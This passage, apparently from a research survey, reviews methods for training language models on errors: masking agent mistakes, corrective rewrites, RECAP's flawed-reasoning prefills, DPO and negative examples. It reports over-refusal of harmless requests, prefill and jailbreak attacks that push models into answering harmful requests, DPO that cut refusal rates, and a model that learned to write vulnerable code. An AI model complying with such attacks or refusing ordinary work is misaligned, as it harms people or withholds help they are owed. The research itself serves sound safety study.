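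The team made three training sets, each with 100 runs per task. In the first, people had checked that the code contained no errors, and Qwen3-32B had written the accompanying reasoning. The other two used the same successful runs by Qwen3-32B, in which the agent makes errors, reads the error messages and recovers. One of these two sets included the errors in the loss, and the other masked them.

| Model | Training | Tasks solved (%) | Steps that caused an error (%) |
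|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 31.8 | 45.8 |
| 4B | Error-free | 33.5 | 57.4 |
| 4B | With errors, unmasked | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 4B | With errors, masked | 41.5 | 31.6 |
| 8B | None | 19.3 | 53.1 |
| 8B | Error-free | 35.2 | 57.8 |
| 8B | With errors, unmasked | 44.9 | 23.7 |
| 8B | With errors, masked | 46.6 | 18.0 |

After error-free training, both models made errors more often than before. Ouyang and colleagues argue that the models had seen no examples of how to recover, so they kept failing once something went wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the error-free runs differed in other ways too. They followed hand-checked code, with reasoning added afterwards, and may have been less varied than runs in which the agent explored for itself.

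The effect of masking is easier to isolate, because the runs were the same with and without it. Masking added seven solved tasks for the smaller model and three for the larger one, which is too few to be sure of an effect. The share of steps that caused an error fell by more than five percentage points in both models, which is stronger evidence because each task involves many steps. For the larger model, replacing the error-free runs with unmasked runs that contained errors added 17 solved tasks, far more than masking did.

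The team also used masking in reinforcement learning, where a run's weight depends on how its reward compares with the average of its group. A successful run with an above-average reward would raise the probability of all its steps, including the errors, so the team gave the errors zero weight. A successful run can also score below average if it took many detours. In that case, the team gave zero weight to the steps where the model recovered, so that training would not discourage recovery. This raised the smaller model's score from 63.1% to 65.9%, a gain of five tasks.

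### Corrections written by a stronger model

A failed run may contain an error that nobody corrects, and masking the error does not supply a correction. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, used a stronger model to correct errors during the run. They first fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat on half of a set of successful expert runs, then had this agent attempt the tasks from the other half while Qwen1.5-110B-Chat monitored it. When the agent made a mistake, Qwen marked the step, explained the error in the first person and gave the right action.

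In one example from an online shopping test, the agent has to buy a beige, long-handled bath brush for less than $40. It finds a suitable brush but selects green. The added text contains an explanation that green does not match the request, and a correction to beige. The mistake stays in the run with zero weight, while the explanation and the correction have full weight. The team kept 708 corrected runs that completed the task, and retrained the original LLaMA model on these and the first half of the expert runs.

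The tests covered shopping, household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld) and simulated science experiments (SciWorld). Scores run from 0 to 1, and "new" marks tests outside the range of the training tasks.

| Training data | Shopping | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new | SciWorld | SciWorld, new | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the expert runs | 0.555 | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.541 | 0.624 |
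| All expert runs | 0.565 | 0.688 | 0.652 | 0.650 | 0.611 | 0.636 |
| Half, plus corrected runs, unmasked | 0.595 | 0.816 | 0.719 | 0.620 | 0.576 | 0.665 |
| Half, plus corrected runs, masked | 0.618 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.664 | 0.660 | 0.672 |

Adding the corrected runs raised the average by 0.041 without masking, and masking added only another 0.007. Masking had larger effects on some groups of tasks. It raised the score by 0.084 on the new SciWorld tasks and lowered it by 0.100, or 14 of 140 tasks, on the familiar ALFWorld ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong actions do little damage in ALFWorld, so a model that has learned some of them explores more. Chance could also explain a good part of these differences, because each row comes from only one trained model.

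The small model made the mistakes in these runs itself, which matters because models in other experiments recognised inserted errors much more readily than natural ones. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a simpler way to collect natural errors. The student model starts a software task, an expert model takes over partway through, and the student's steps get no weight in the loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses masking within a single answer. When the model's first attempt is wrong, only the critique and revision that follow count in the loss.

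### Unsafe and over-cautious starts

All the methods so far train on text that already contains a recovery or at least some good steps. In reinforcement learning, the developer can supply only the error, as a prefill, and let the model produce the recovery itself. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) uses this approach to make models safer, in a method called RECAP.

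The team first showed how easily the opening of its reasoning can mislead a model. DSQwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, gave safe answers to 72% of 313 harmful requests. When its reasoning had to start with the first 200 words of reasoning from a much smaller, less safe model, the figure fell to 35%.

RECAP uses such openings in training. For harmful requests, it sampled five reasoning traces from a weakly safeguarded 7-billion-parameter model and used another model to pick an unsafe one. For harmless requests, it fine-tuned the same small model on safety data until the model often refused them, then took its reasoning on questions such as how to stop a running Python program. Each opening was 500 words long. The model being trained had to continue the opening, and the reward depended only on the final answer. A model that simply followed the opening would help with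 the harmful request or refuse the harmless one, and receive a low reward.

The prefilled tokens do not enter the loss. If the opening has ℓ tokens, the weights are

wₜ = 0 for t ≤ ℓ

wₜ = (R − mean) / sd for t > ℓ

where R is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) come from the 16 answers that the model writes to the same prompt. Suppose that 4 of the 16 continuations are safe, with a reward of 1, and 12 are unsafe, with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the tokens of each safe continuation get a weight of about 1.73 and those of each unsafe one about −0.58.

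In this design, the mask probably matters less than in fine-tuning. All 16 answers share the same opening, and their weights add up to zero (4 × 1.73 − 12 × 0.58 ≈ 0). If the opening counted in the loss, the upward and downward pushes on its tokens' probabilities would largely cancel. Fine-tuning has no negative weights to cancel the positive ones, so it always pushes up the probability of an unmasked error.

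The team trained on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the requests had a flawed opening, but none of the mathematics problems did. The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Llama-8B before | Llama-8B, ordinary RL | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, ordinary RL | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
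|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, safe answers | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same with an unsafe opening | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Disguised requests (Fortress) | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Harmless requests, helpful answers (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Harmless requests, helpful answers (Fortress) | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
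| MATH-500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2024, best of 16 tries | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

Better results on unsafe openings were to be expected, since the model practised on them, though the test openings came from a different model. The gains of 12 to 18 points on disguised requests are more important because those tests had no prefill. Llama also became safer without refusing more harmless requests, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it refuse more of them. The differences in mathematics are small, and the one on AIME is a single problem. They show that the training did not harm mathematical ability, but they are little evidence that it helped.

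Language models supplied both the rewards and most of the scores, so the trained model might simply have learned to write answers that language models rate highly. To check, Peng and colleagues had three people rate 250 answers to harmful and disguised requests. The raters judged 92.8% of the RECAP model's answers safe, compared with 82.0% after ordinary training. The automatic scores were nearly the same.

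The prefilled opening needs to be flawed. When harmful requests came with an opening of safe reasoning, the model ended up less safe than with no prefilled opening, because it could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning. The model also needs practice starting on its own. When every harmful request came with an unsafe opening, the model did not learn to start safely, and its safety scores were lower than when only half did. Openings of up to 500 words helped, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined.

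RECAP models stop to reconsider more often, on 74% of the WildJailbreak requests compared with 44% after ordinary training. But more frequent reconsidering can't fully explain their safer answers. In one attack, the team replaced the entire reasoning trace with unsafe text, so the model had to go straight to its answer. Llama still answered safely 98% of the time after RECAP, compared with 70% after ordinary training. It seems to have learned both to correct unsafe reasoning as it goes and to disregard it when writing the answer.

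### Flawed starts in mathematics

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, applied the idea to competition problems. For each problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote a first step with one error. One step gave the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n. Qwen3-4B had to continue from the flawed step, with instructions to correct any errors it noticed. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

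The team tested each model on 100 ordinary problems from MATH-500, and on 100 problems with a misleading first step.

| Training | Ordinary problems (%) | Misleading starts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning without flawed starts | 41 | 19 |
| With calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| With reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| With both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

The model given the mixed training solved five more problems with misleading starts than the model given ordinary reinforcement learning, and the same number of ordinary problems. With 100 problems, each score on misleading starts has a standard error of about four points, so a difference of five could easily be chance. Amjith and colleagues also say that the overlap between the error ranges prevents strong conclusions. The ranking of the error types is based on even smaller differences.

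The effect may also be smaller in mathematics because recovery is harder. The request alone is enough to show that a model should stop planning a cyberattack, but recovering from a wrong angle formula requires finding the error, replacing the formula and then solving the problem. The training was also much lighter, with 500 problems and only two answers to each. A pair of answers is useful for training only if one is right and the other wrong. If a fifth of the model's answers are right, about a third of the pairs meet this condition (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32).

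### When the mask makes a difference

Masking changed the average score of models trained from scratch by at most 0.2 points on the computer-generated problems of Ye and colleagues. For the software and satellite agents, it usually changed the score by one to four points on the same runs. These results need not conflict, because the errors and the training were very different.

The false starts in the computer-written problems were random, but the errors in an agent's runs reflect the habits of the model that produced them. In the runs used by Tao and colleagues, that model often tried to view lines beyond the end of a file or gave line numbers in the wrong format. The team automatically repaired these calls where possible. If a student model copies an error that recurs in the same form, that error can become its most probable action.

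The satellite agents provide some indirect evidence for this. Ouyang and colleagues tested them at a temperature of 0.1, which is low enough that errors scattered thinly over many alternatives should almost never appear. The unmasked models still made more errors than the masked ones, so some of the copied errors had probably become the preferred choice. The same mistake had many chances to recur, since there were 100 runs for each of only 12 tasks. A direct test would compare masking on random errors with masking on systematic ones, but none of these teams did this.

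The kind of training matters too. When Ye and colleagues adapted a finished model with their smallest LoRA instead of training one from scratch, masking made a difference of 5.3 points. Agent training is closer to this case, since it adapts a finished model with about a thousand to tens of thousands of runs. A copied error also does more harm when an agent makes it. A false start in a word problem wastes a few tokens, whereas an agent's mistake can change files or use up one of a limited number of steps.

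To mask errors, a developer has to find them, which is much harder in real runs than in program-generated problems. Error messages take no extra work to produce and are fairly reliable, but they reveal only mistakes that cause an immediate failure. A critic can find a bad edit that runs without an error message, but it misses most harmful steps and flags some good ones.

Even people who label steps by hand face awkward choices, because a step can be partly right. In a run that JetBrains Research labelled, the agent wrote a script to reproduce a bug, got one line wrong and fixed it two steps later. The team did not count the script as a mistake, since the rest of it was correct. A model trained on that run would therefore learn to write the faulty line along with the useful script, and then to fix it.

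## Training against wrong answers

A negative weight makes a model's existing errors less likely, which masking does not do. Reinforcement learning applies negative weights to wrong answers the model has just written, and training on preference pairs usually applies them to wrong answers collected in advance. In both cases, the probability taken from the wrong text goes to other text.

### Where the probability goes

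A language model computes a score z for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

The log-probability of a wrong token w is therefore

log p(w) = z_w − log Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

The slope of log p(w), the log-probability of the wrong token w, is 1 − p(w) with respect to w's own score and −p(v) with respect to the score of any other token v. A step down this slope lowers w's score by 1 − p(w) times the step size and raises the score of each other token v by p(v) times the step size.

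Suppose a model gives 112 a probability of 0.6 after "17 × 6 =", the correct 102 a probability of 0.3, and 92 a probability of 0.1. The table shows the effect of penalising 112 with steps of size 1, applied directly to the scores.

| Token | Before | Change in score, first step | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0.60 | −0.4 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 102 | 0.30 | +0.3 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
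| 92 | 0.10 | +0.1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The first step lowers the probability of 112 by 0.16, and 0.14 of that moves to 102. The method works here because the model's second most probable answer, 102, is correct. If 92 had started at 0.3 and 102 at 0.1, the same two steps would have made 92 the most probable answer and left 102 at 0.13. Real training takes much smaller steps, and it changes parameters that all tokens share instead of changing the scores directly.

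The factor 1 − p(w) also means a penalty hardly affects tokens to which the model already gives a high probability. Once the flawed pencil solution contains 112, a competent model might give a probability of 0.98 to 92, the correct result of 112 − 20, so a penalty on the whole solution lowers that token's score by only 0.02. Zhu and colleagues point out that this protects grammar and other basic knowledge when training penalises whole answers.

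As a wrong token becomes rare, however, the factor approaches 1, so the push against the token gets stronger. This does little harm if the model generates its own training answers, because it seldom produces a token it has learned to avoid, so the penalties stop. With a fixed collection of wrong answers, training keeps penalizing the same token however unlikely it has become.

### Learning only from wrong answers

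Zhu and colleagues tested how much the penalties contribute to reinforcement learning by training one copy of a model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. They used 7,500 problems from MATH and had the model write eight answers to each. For comparison, they trained other copies on both kinds of answer with two standard algorithms, GRPO and PPO. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, as in the Olmo system, and PPO compares it with a second network's estimate.

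The team measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The table shows pass@k percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, based on 256 answers to each test problem. The last row shows results for a weighted mixture described below.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 16 tries | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 16 tries | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
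| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Wrong answers, and right ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

With one try at each MATH problem, the copy trained only on wrong answers came within a point of both standard algorithms, though training never rewarded it for a right answer. With 256 tries, it solved as many problems as the untrained model. The copy trained only on right answers scored 5.7 points lower, and was already behind the untrained model at four tries. The last column for AIME 2025 is less reliable because the test has only 30 problems, so the lead of 53.3 over 46.7 is a difference of two problems.

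The entropy of the models' predictions helps to explain these results. On test problems, entropy stayed close to its original level in the copy trained on wrong answers and fell quickly in the copy trained on right ones. Rewarding a right answer raises the probability of its tokens and lowers the probability of all the alternatives, including those that lead to other right answers. After many updates, the model keeps writing nearly the same solution, so extra tries add little.

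Yet in theory the two copies have the same goal. Every answer is either right or wrong, so the probabilities of a right answer and a wrong one add up to 1, and lowering one raises the other by the same amount. If training could average over every answer the model might write, both updates would be identical. The difference must therefore come from practical details, such as learning from only eight answers per problem and making several updates before collecting new ones. With few samples, a reward favours the solution the model happened to write, while a penalty leaves all the unsampled solutions available.

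A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which has a good alternative to short answers because it can also reason at length before it answers. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this reasoning mode switched off. Learning only from wrong answers raised its score on MATH with one try to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the mode switched on, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Learning only from right answers brought no improvement and lowered some scores, probably because it reinforced the short answers the model was already giving. For the NeurIPS 2025 version, they added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reached the same conclusion for all three models.

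Accuracy fell noticeably after hundreds of updates with penalties alone, which suggests that the protection for established knowledge eventually fails. Keeping the right answers at a tenth of their usual weight prevented this decline and gave the best or nearly the best results in most columns of the table.

### Preference pairs and their failure

A preference pair combines a penalty with a reward. The standard way to train on such pairs is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ to the same prompt, the loss is

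L = − log σ(β · gap)

gap = log [p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)] − log [p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)]

Here p₀ is the probability under the model before this training, σ is the same squeezing function as in GLOW, and β is a constant. Each update raises the log-probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, both with weight β · σ(−β · gap). The gap is zero at the start, so the σ term is 0.5. As the gap grows, this term falls towards zero and the updates shrink. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model's output to degenerate.

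The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while the better answer becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the better answer ten times less likely and the worse one a thousand times less likely. The gap is then log 100, or about 4.6, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both answers did become much less likely after DPO, on test data as well as training data.

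Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reproduced the effect by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. In each run, the prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was mostly harmless, because the probability moved to variants such as lower-case "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of the opposite answer, "Yes", rose sharply.

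This can happen because a model computes every token's score by comparing the same internal state with that token's vector, and training moves that state. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Each token's score then changes according to how well its vector lines up with that difference. If training changed each score separately, the reward and the penalty would cancel for every other token, and only the scores of "No" and "Never" would change, with "No" rising and "Never" falling.

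An invented example with two-number vectors shows how "Yes" can benefit. The first number is how negative a word is, and the second is how common it is as a one-word reply. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, 1).

| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0.5) | +0.30 |
| Never | (1.2, −0.5) | −0.74 |
| Yes | (−1, 0.5) | +0.70 |

Both answers are negative, so subtracting one from the other removes the property that separates "No" from "Yes". The remaining difference favours "Yes" more than it favours the answer training was meant to reward.

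Longer answers can fail in the same way if the model represents them similarly. Razin and colleagues measure this with

similarity = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the better and the worse answer. When they trained three models on pairs with different levels of similarity, the better answers lost more probability the higher the similarity was. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the loss.

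In a test on safety, DPO made two models refuse harmful requests less often, though it was meant to make them refuse more. The team had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each harmful request in a set, then trained it to prefer refusing. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a separate model picked the better one. Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

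Training only on the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rates instead. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the better answers also prevented the drop, but raised the rates less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so the displaced probability may usually go to answers that are just as good.

### Giving wrong traces less weight

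DPO can also become unstable on long reasoning traces, as Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Harnessing Negative Signals*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 78,000 correct traces from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it against errors using 53,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect trace for the same problem.

A larger β makes the updates shrink at a smaller gap. With β = 0.1, a gap of 10 lowers the factor σ from 0.5 to 0.27, while with β = 0.001 this takes a gap of 1,000. With the learning rate tuned for each setting, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked higher with β = 0.001 (82.3%) than with β = 0.01 (81.2%). At a higher learning rate, however, the run with β = 0.001 collapsed, and accuracy fell along with the probabilities of both correct and incorrect traces.

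The team's own method, REDI, has no β and no comparison with the original model. Its loss is

L = − log p(y⁺) / |y⁺| + α · log p(y⁻) / |y⁻|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the trace and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning on correct traces. With α = 1, the reward and the penalty have equal weight, and training at the higher learning rate collapsed again. With α = 0.8, the same learning rate caused no collapse.

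Such a small change may help because the loss now rises when both traces become less likely together. If the average log-probability per token falls by 1 in both traces, the loss stays the same with α = 1 but rises by 0.2 with α = 0.8. The loss still has no lower limit, because the incorrect trace can become ever less likely, so a longer or more aggressive run might collapse anyway.

The table shows average scores on five tests, mostly of mathematics, with standard errors of 0.3 or 0.4 points.

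| Fine-tuning on correct traces | Training on pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 passes | None | 41.9 |
| 3 passes | DPO | 47.2 |
| 3 passes | Equal weights (α = 1) | 47.7 |
| 3 passes | REDI (α = 0.8) | 48.3 |
| 5 passes | None | 45.8 |
| 5 passes | REDI (α = 0.8) | 49.5 |

REDI added 6.4 points to the model trained for three passes, but that model was still learning from the correct traces, and two more passes on those traces without REDI added 3.9 points. The 3.7 points REDI added after five passes, when ordinary fine-tuning had stopped helping, are a fairer measure of the pairs' effect. The five-pass model with REDI also scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which scored 48.6 after training on 800,000 examples. Setting α to 0.8 gave only 0.6 points more than equal weights, a difference that could be chance, and its main advantage is that it tolerates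 a higher learning rate. Values of 0.5 and 0.2 gave worse results.

### Which wrong answers teach most

A wrong answer can be almost right or complete nonsense. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) compared the two in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* They used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions on school science. One copy of Mistral-7B learned to write correct answers, and a second copy learned to write wrong ones by ordinary fine-tuning. To answer a test question, they picked the option with the highest value of

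log p(answer | first copy) − log p(answer | second copy)

The negative sign therefore comes in only at the test, when a high probability from the second copy counts against an option.

Fine-tuning on 6,615 correct answers raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.3%, and subtracting the second copy raised it to 81.2%. Most of this gain came early, with nearly 15 points added between 64 and 128 wrong answers. The result was similar when the original model replaced the first copy, so the method hardly needed training on correct answers. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers cannot contain the facts needed for the test, so the model must have learned them earlier.

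They then varied the wrong answers. For a question about which substance is a compound, where the correct answer was table salt, a near miss was "salt water", another of the options. An irrelevant answer came from a different science question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", came from another test. Near misses worked best, but even unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70%, higher than all the correct answers did.

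Unrelated answers are unlikely to teach a model which scientific claims are false. The subtraction may help partly because it cancels whatever makes an option's wording likely regardless of the question. The second copy may also learn what wrong exam options typically look like, which would explain part of the advantage of near misses. Neither effect would help much with writing an answer from scratch, and the method cannot easily generate text.

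Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested near misses on written solutions. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write convincing wrong solutions. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer received the highest reward, plus a bonus if other models rated its reasoning highly. Correct solutions received little reward, and badly formatted solutions lost a point. The team then used this model's wrong solutions as the worse answers in DPO, with the target model's own correct solutions as the better ones.

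The target models had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows their average accuracy on five mathematics and two science tests. These averages are recalculated from the individual scores, because the paper divides the sum of its seven scores by eight.

| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Copying wrong traces | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
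| DPO, ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO, wrong answers from a model trained with a simpler reward | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| DPO, plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only the plausible wrong answers improved all three models. The gains were small, between 0.3 and 0.6 points, and uneven across tests. Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.8 points on one science test and lost 3.5 on the other.

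The models may have done poorly after training against ordinary wrong answers simply because they stopped giving their answers in the expected form, not because the wrong answers lacked plausibility. Both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama scored 21.2% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Without GPQA, Llama's average was higher with ordinary wrong answers than with plausible ones (28.5 against 27.8), but Qwen2.5-3B still did badly with ordinary ones.

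Ordinary wrong answers mostly had faulty logic, while plausible ones more often applied a wrong theorem or fact within an otherwise coherent argument. Di and colleagues argue that a model must make finer distinctions to reject the plausible ones. The plausible answers still had to be wrong. When the team removed that requirement and trained Qwen2.5-7B without prior reinforcement learning, training lowered its average mathematics score from 33.3 to 27.0. DPO was then presumably penalising some correct solutions, as it would with a faulty answer key.

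A near miss shares its format and much of its method with a correct solution, but it contains an error that the penalty can target. The similar pairs that did damage in the safety experiment were refusals that differed in style but hardly at all in what made them acceptable, so the penalty applied to refusing itself. Penalizing a near miss could still lower the probability of everything it shares with the correct solution. Di and colleagues did not report whether their correct solutions became less likely.

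### Good steps in failed runs

Giving a wrong answer a single mark penalises its correct steps along with its mistakes. This is the problem of credit assignment, and it gets worse as answers get longer. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) addressed it for mathematics in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. When they used DPO on arbitrary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, adding more problems barely improved the results.

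Their alternative looks for the step that ruins the solution. From each point in a wrong solution, the model writes several continuations, and the share that reach the right answer estimates its chance of success from that point. A step's value, called its advantage, is the chance after the step minus the chance before it. In the pencil problem, a model might have an 80% chance at the start and 5% after writing "17 × 6 = 112", so that step's advantage is −0.75. The subtraction that follows leaves the chance at 5%, so its advantage is zero and it deserves no penalty.

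Setlur and colleagues cut off each wrong solution after the first step from which the model usually failed, and used the shortened text as the worse answer in DPO. This improved results about as much as training on eight times as many problems with correct solutions. Extra data reduced errors slowly, so the gain is smaller than the eightfold figure suggests. The team estimated that the error rate falls in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of examples, which means eight times the data would remove about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

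Penalising individual steps also corrected a problem with training only on right answers. Some solutions reach the right answer despite a wrong or irrelevant step, and a model trained on many of them learns the bad steps too. Continuations from such a step fail more often than they succeed, so the method can identify the step and penalise it.

Agents have a worse version of the problem, because their runs are long and trying continuations takes much more time. In *STEP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. They compared 100 failed runs with successful ones by hand. In 78 of the failures, part of the run was identical to part of a successful run, and 38.56% of all the steps were valid.

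Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a good step more likely even if the step also appears in wrong answers. Suppose that two of eight runs succeed. In GRPO, each success gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A good step that appears in both successes and three of the failures has a total weight of 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = 1.72, so it becomes more likely. With few runs, though, a good step may appear only in failures by chance. When all the runs on a problem fail, the scheme that gives every wrong answer −1 penalises every good step in them.

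STEP discards failed runs and gives each step of a successful run the weight (1 − s) · R, where R is the reward and s is the agent's recent success rate on the task. With a reward of 1, a step has a weight of 0.8 if the agent solves the task 20% of the time, and 0.1 if it solves the task 90% of the time. The agent learned faster with STEP than with GRPO applied to whole runs, but STEP also used more attempts on hard tasks, so discarding failures may account for only part of the gain.

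The method's last stage uses negative weights again. For tasks with a low success rate, the model proposes other actions at each step of a successful run, and training penalises those that do not match the original action. This avoids penalising good steps in failed runs, but it may penalise alternatives that would have worked equally well.

Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, keep the failed attempts and penalise only the last part of each. Their models answer questions about small details in large images, such as the text on a distant sign, and can zoom in on any region. Most attempts failed because the model gave up or answered before it had looked at enough of the image.

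When a model answers wrongly in training, the method removes its last piece of reasoning and the answer but keeps the record of where the model has looked. It then adds a sentence encouraging the model to inspect another region and forces it to zoom in again. This continues until the model answers correctly or runs out of attempts. The removed part becomes a separate training example, in which the earlier search stays in the text with zero weight and only the premature reasoning and answer are penalized.

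On the hardest problems in the VisualProbe test, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.0% after this training and 50.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the 16-point difference came from the penalty.

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.8 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 62.7 |
| Continued search, no penalty on removed answers | 73.0 | 66.0 | 65.1 | 67.8 |
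| Continued search, with the penalty | 78.7 | 67.5 | 66.0 | 70.3 |

On hard problems, nearly all of the gain came from the other parts of the method, mainly the continued search. Groups in which every attempt fails give no signal about correctness, and the forced retries reduced their number by about 40%. The penalty helped most on easy problems, where it added 5.7 points, perhaps because answering too soon does the most harm when the model could have found the detail quickly.

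A premature answer is unusually easy to locate because it comes at the end of a run, so the method needs no judge or sampled continuations. It would not catch a mistake made earlier in the search, such as misreading a sign and then looking in the wrong part of the image. Sarch and colleagues did not test a version that penalised the whole failed attempt after each retry, so their results show that the penalty helps but not how much of its benefit depends on leaving the earlier steps unpenalised.

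## Warnings, disclaimers and quality tags

A developer can also label an error and train on it at full weight. Warnings such as "DO NOT USE" label only the bad text, while quality tags also label the good text.

In the pencil problem, the model learns to write 112 after a warning or a "bad" tag. With tags, it also learns to write 102 after "good", so the user can ask for 102 by setting the tag to "good".

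### Warnings above insecure code

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar tested whether warnings keep a model from learning to write insecure code. Enkhbayar trained several versions of Llama-3.2-3B, each on clean code mixed with one other kind of text, then asked each version for programs that could easily contain a vulnerability, such as database queries and login functions.

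| Text added to the clean code | Outputs with vulnerable code (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7 |
| Vulnerable code, unlabelled | 83.3 |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7 |
| Descriptions of vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3 |
| Stories and news articles that mention hacking | 23.3 |
| Extra secure code | 10.0 |

All these rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so each probably comes from 30 outputs. That would mean 25 vulnerable programs without warnings and 23 with them. The difference is not statistically significant, but 30 outputs each are too few to show that the two kinds of training are equivalent. A rough 95% interval for the effect of warnings runs from a 27-percentage-point decrease in the rate to a 13-point increase. The difference between training with warnings and no training is much clearer, at 23 vulnerable programs against 5. Warnings did not stop this model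 from learning to write vulnerable code, though the evidence comes from one author and one small model.

Every output of the warning-trained model also contained the warning. The model had learned to write the whole pattern, label included. Its overall rate of vulnerable code is

P(vulnerable) = P(warning) · P(vulnerable | warning) + P(no warning) · P(vulnerable | no warning)

Because the model always wrote a warning, the test measured only the first term. The model might have written secure code if something had kept it from writing the warning, but the experiment can't show whether it would have.

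Enkhbayar also looked at the internal activity of another model, Gemma-2-2B. A feature linked to running code was about equally active when the model wrote vulnerable code with and without a warning, and far less active when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model does not distinguish warning about a vulnerability from creating one. But the model was writing vulnerable code in both cases, so one would expect similar activity whether or not it makes that distinction.

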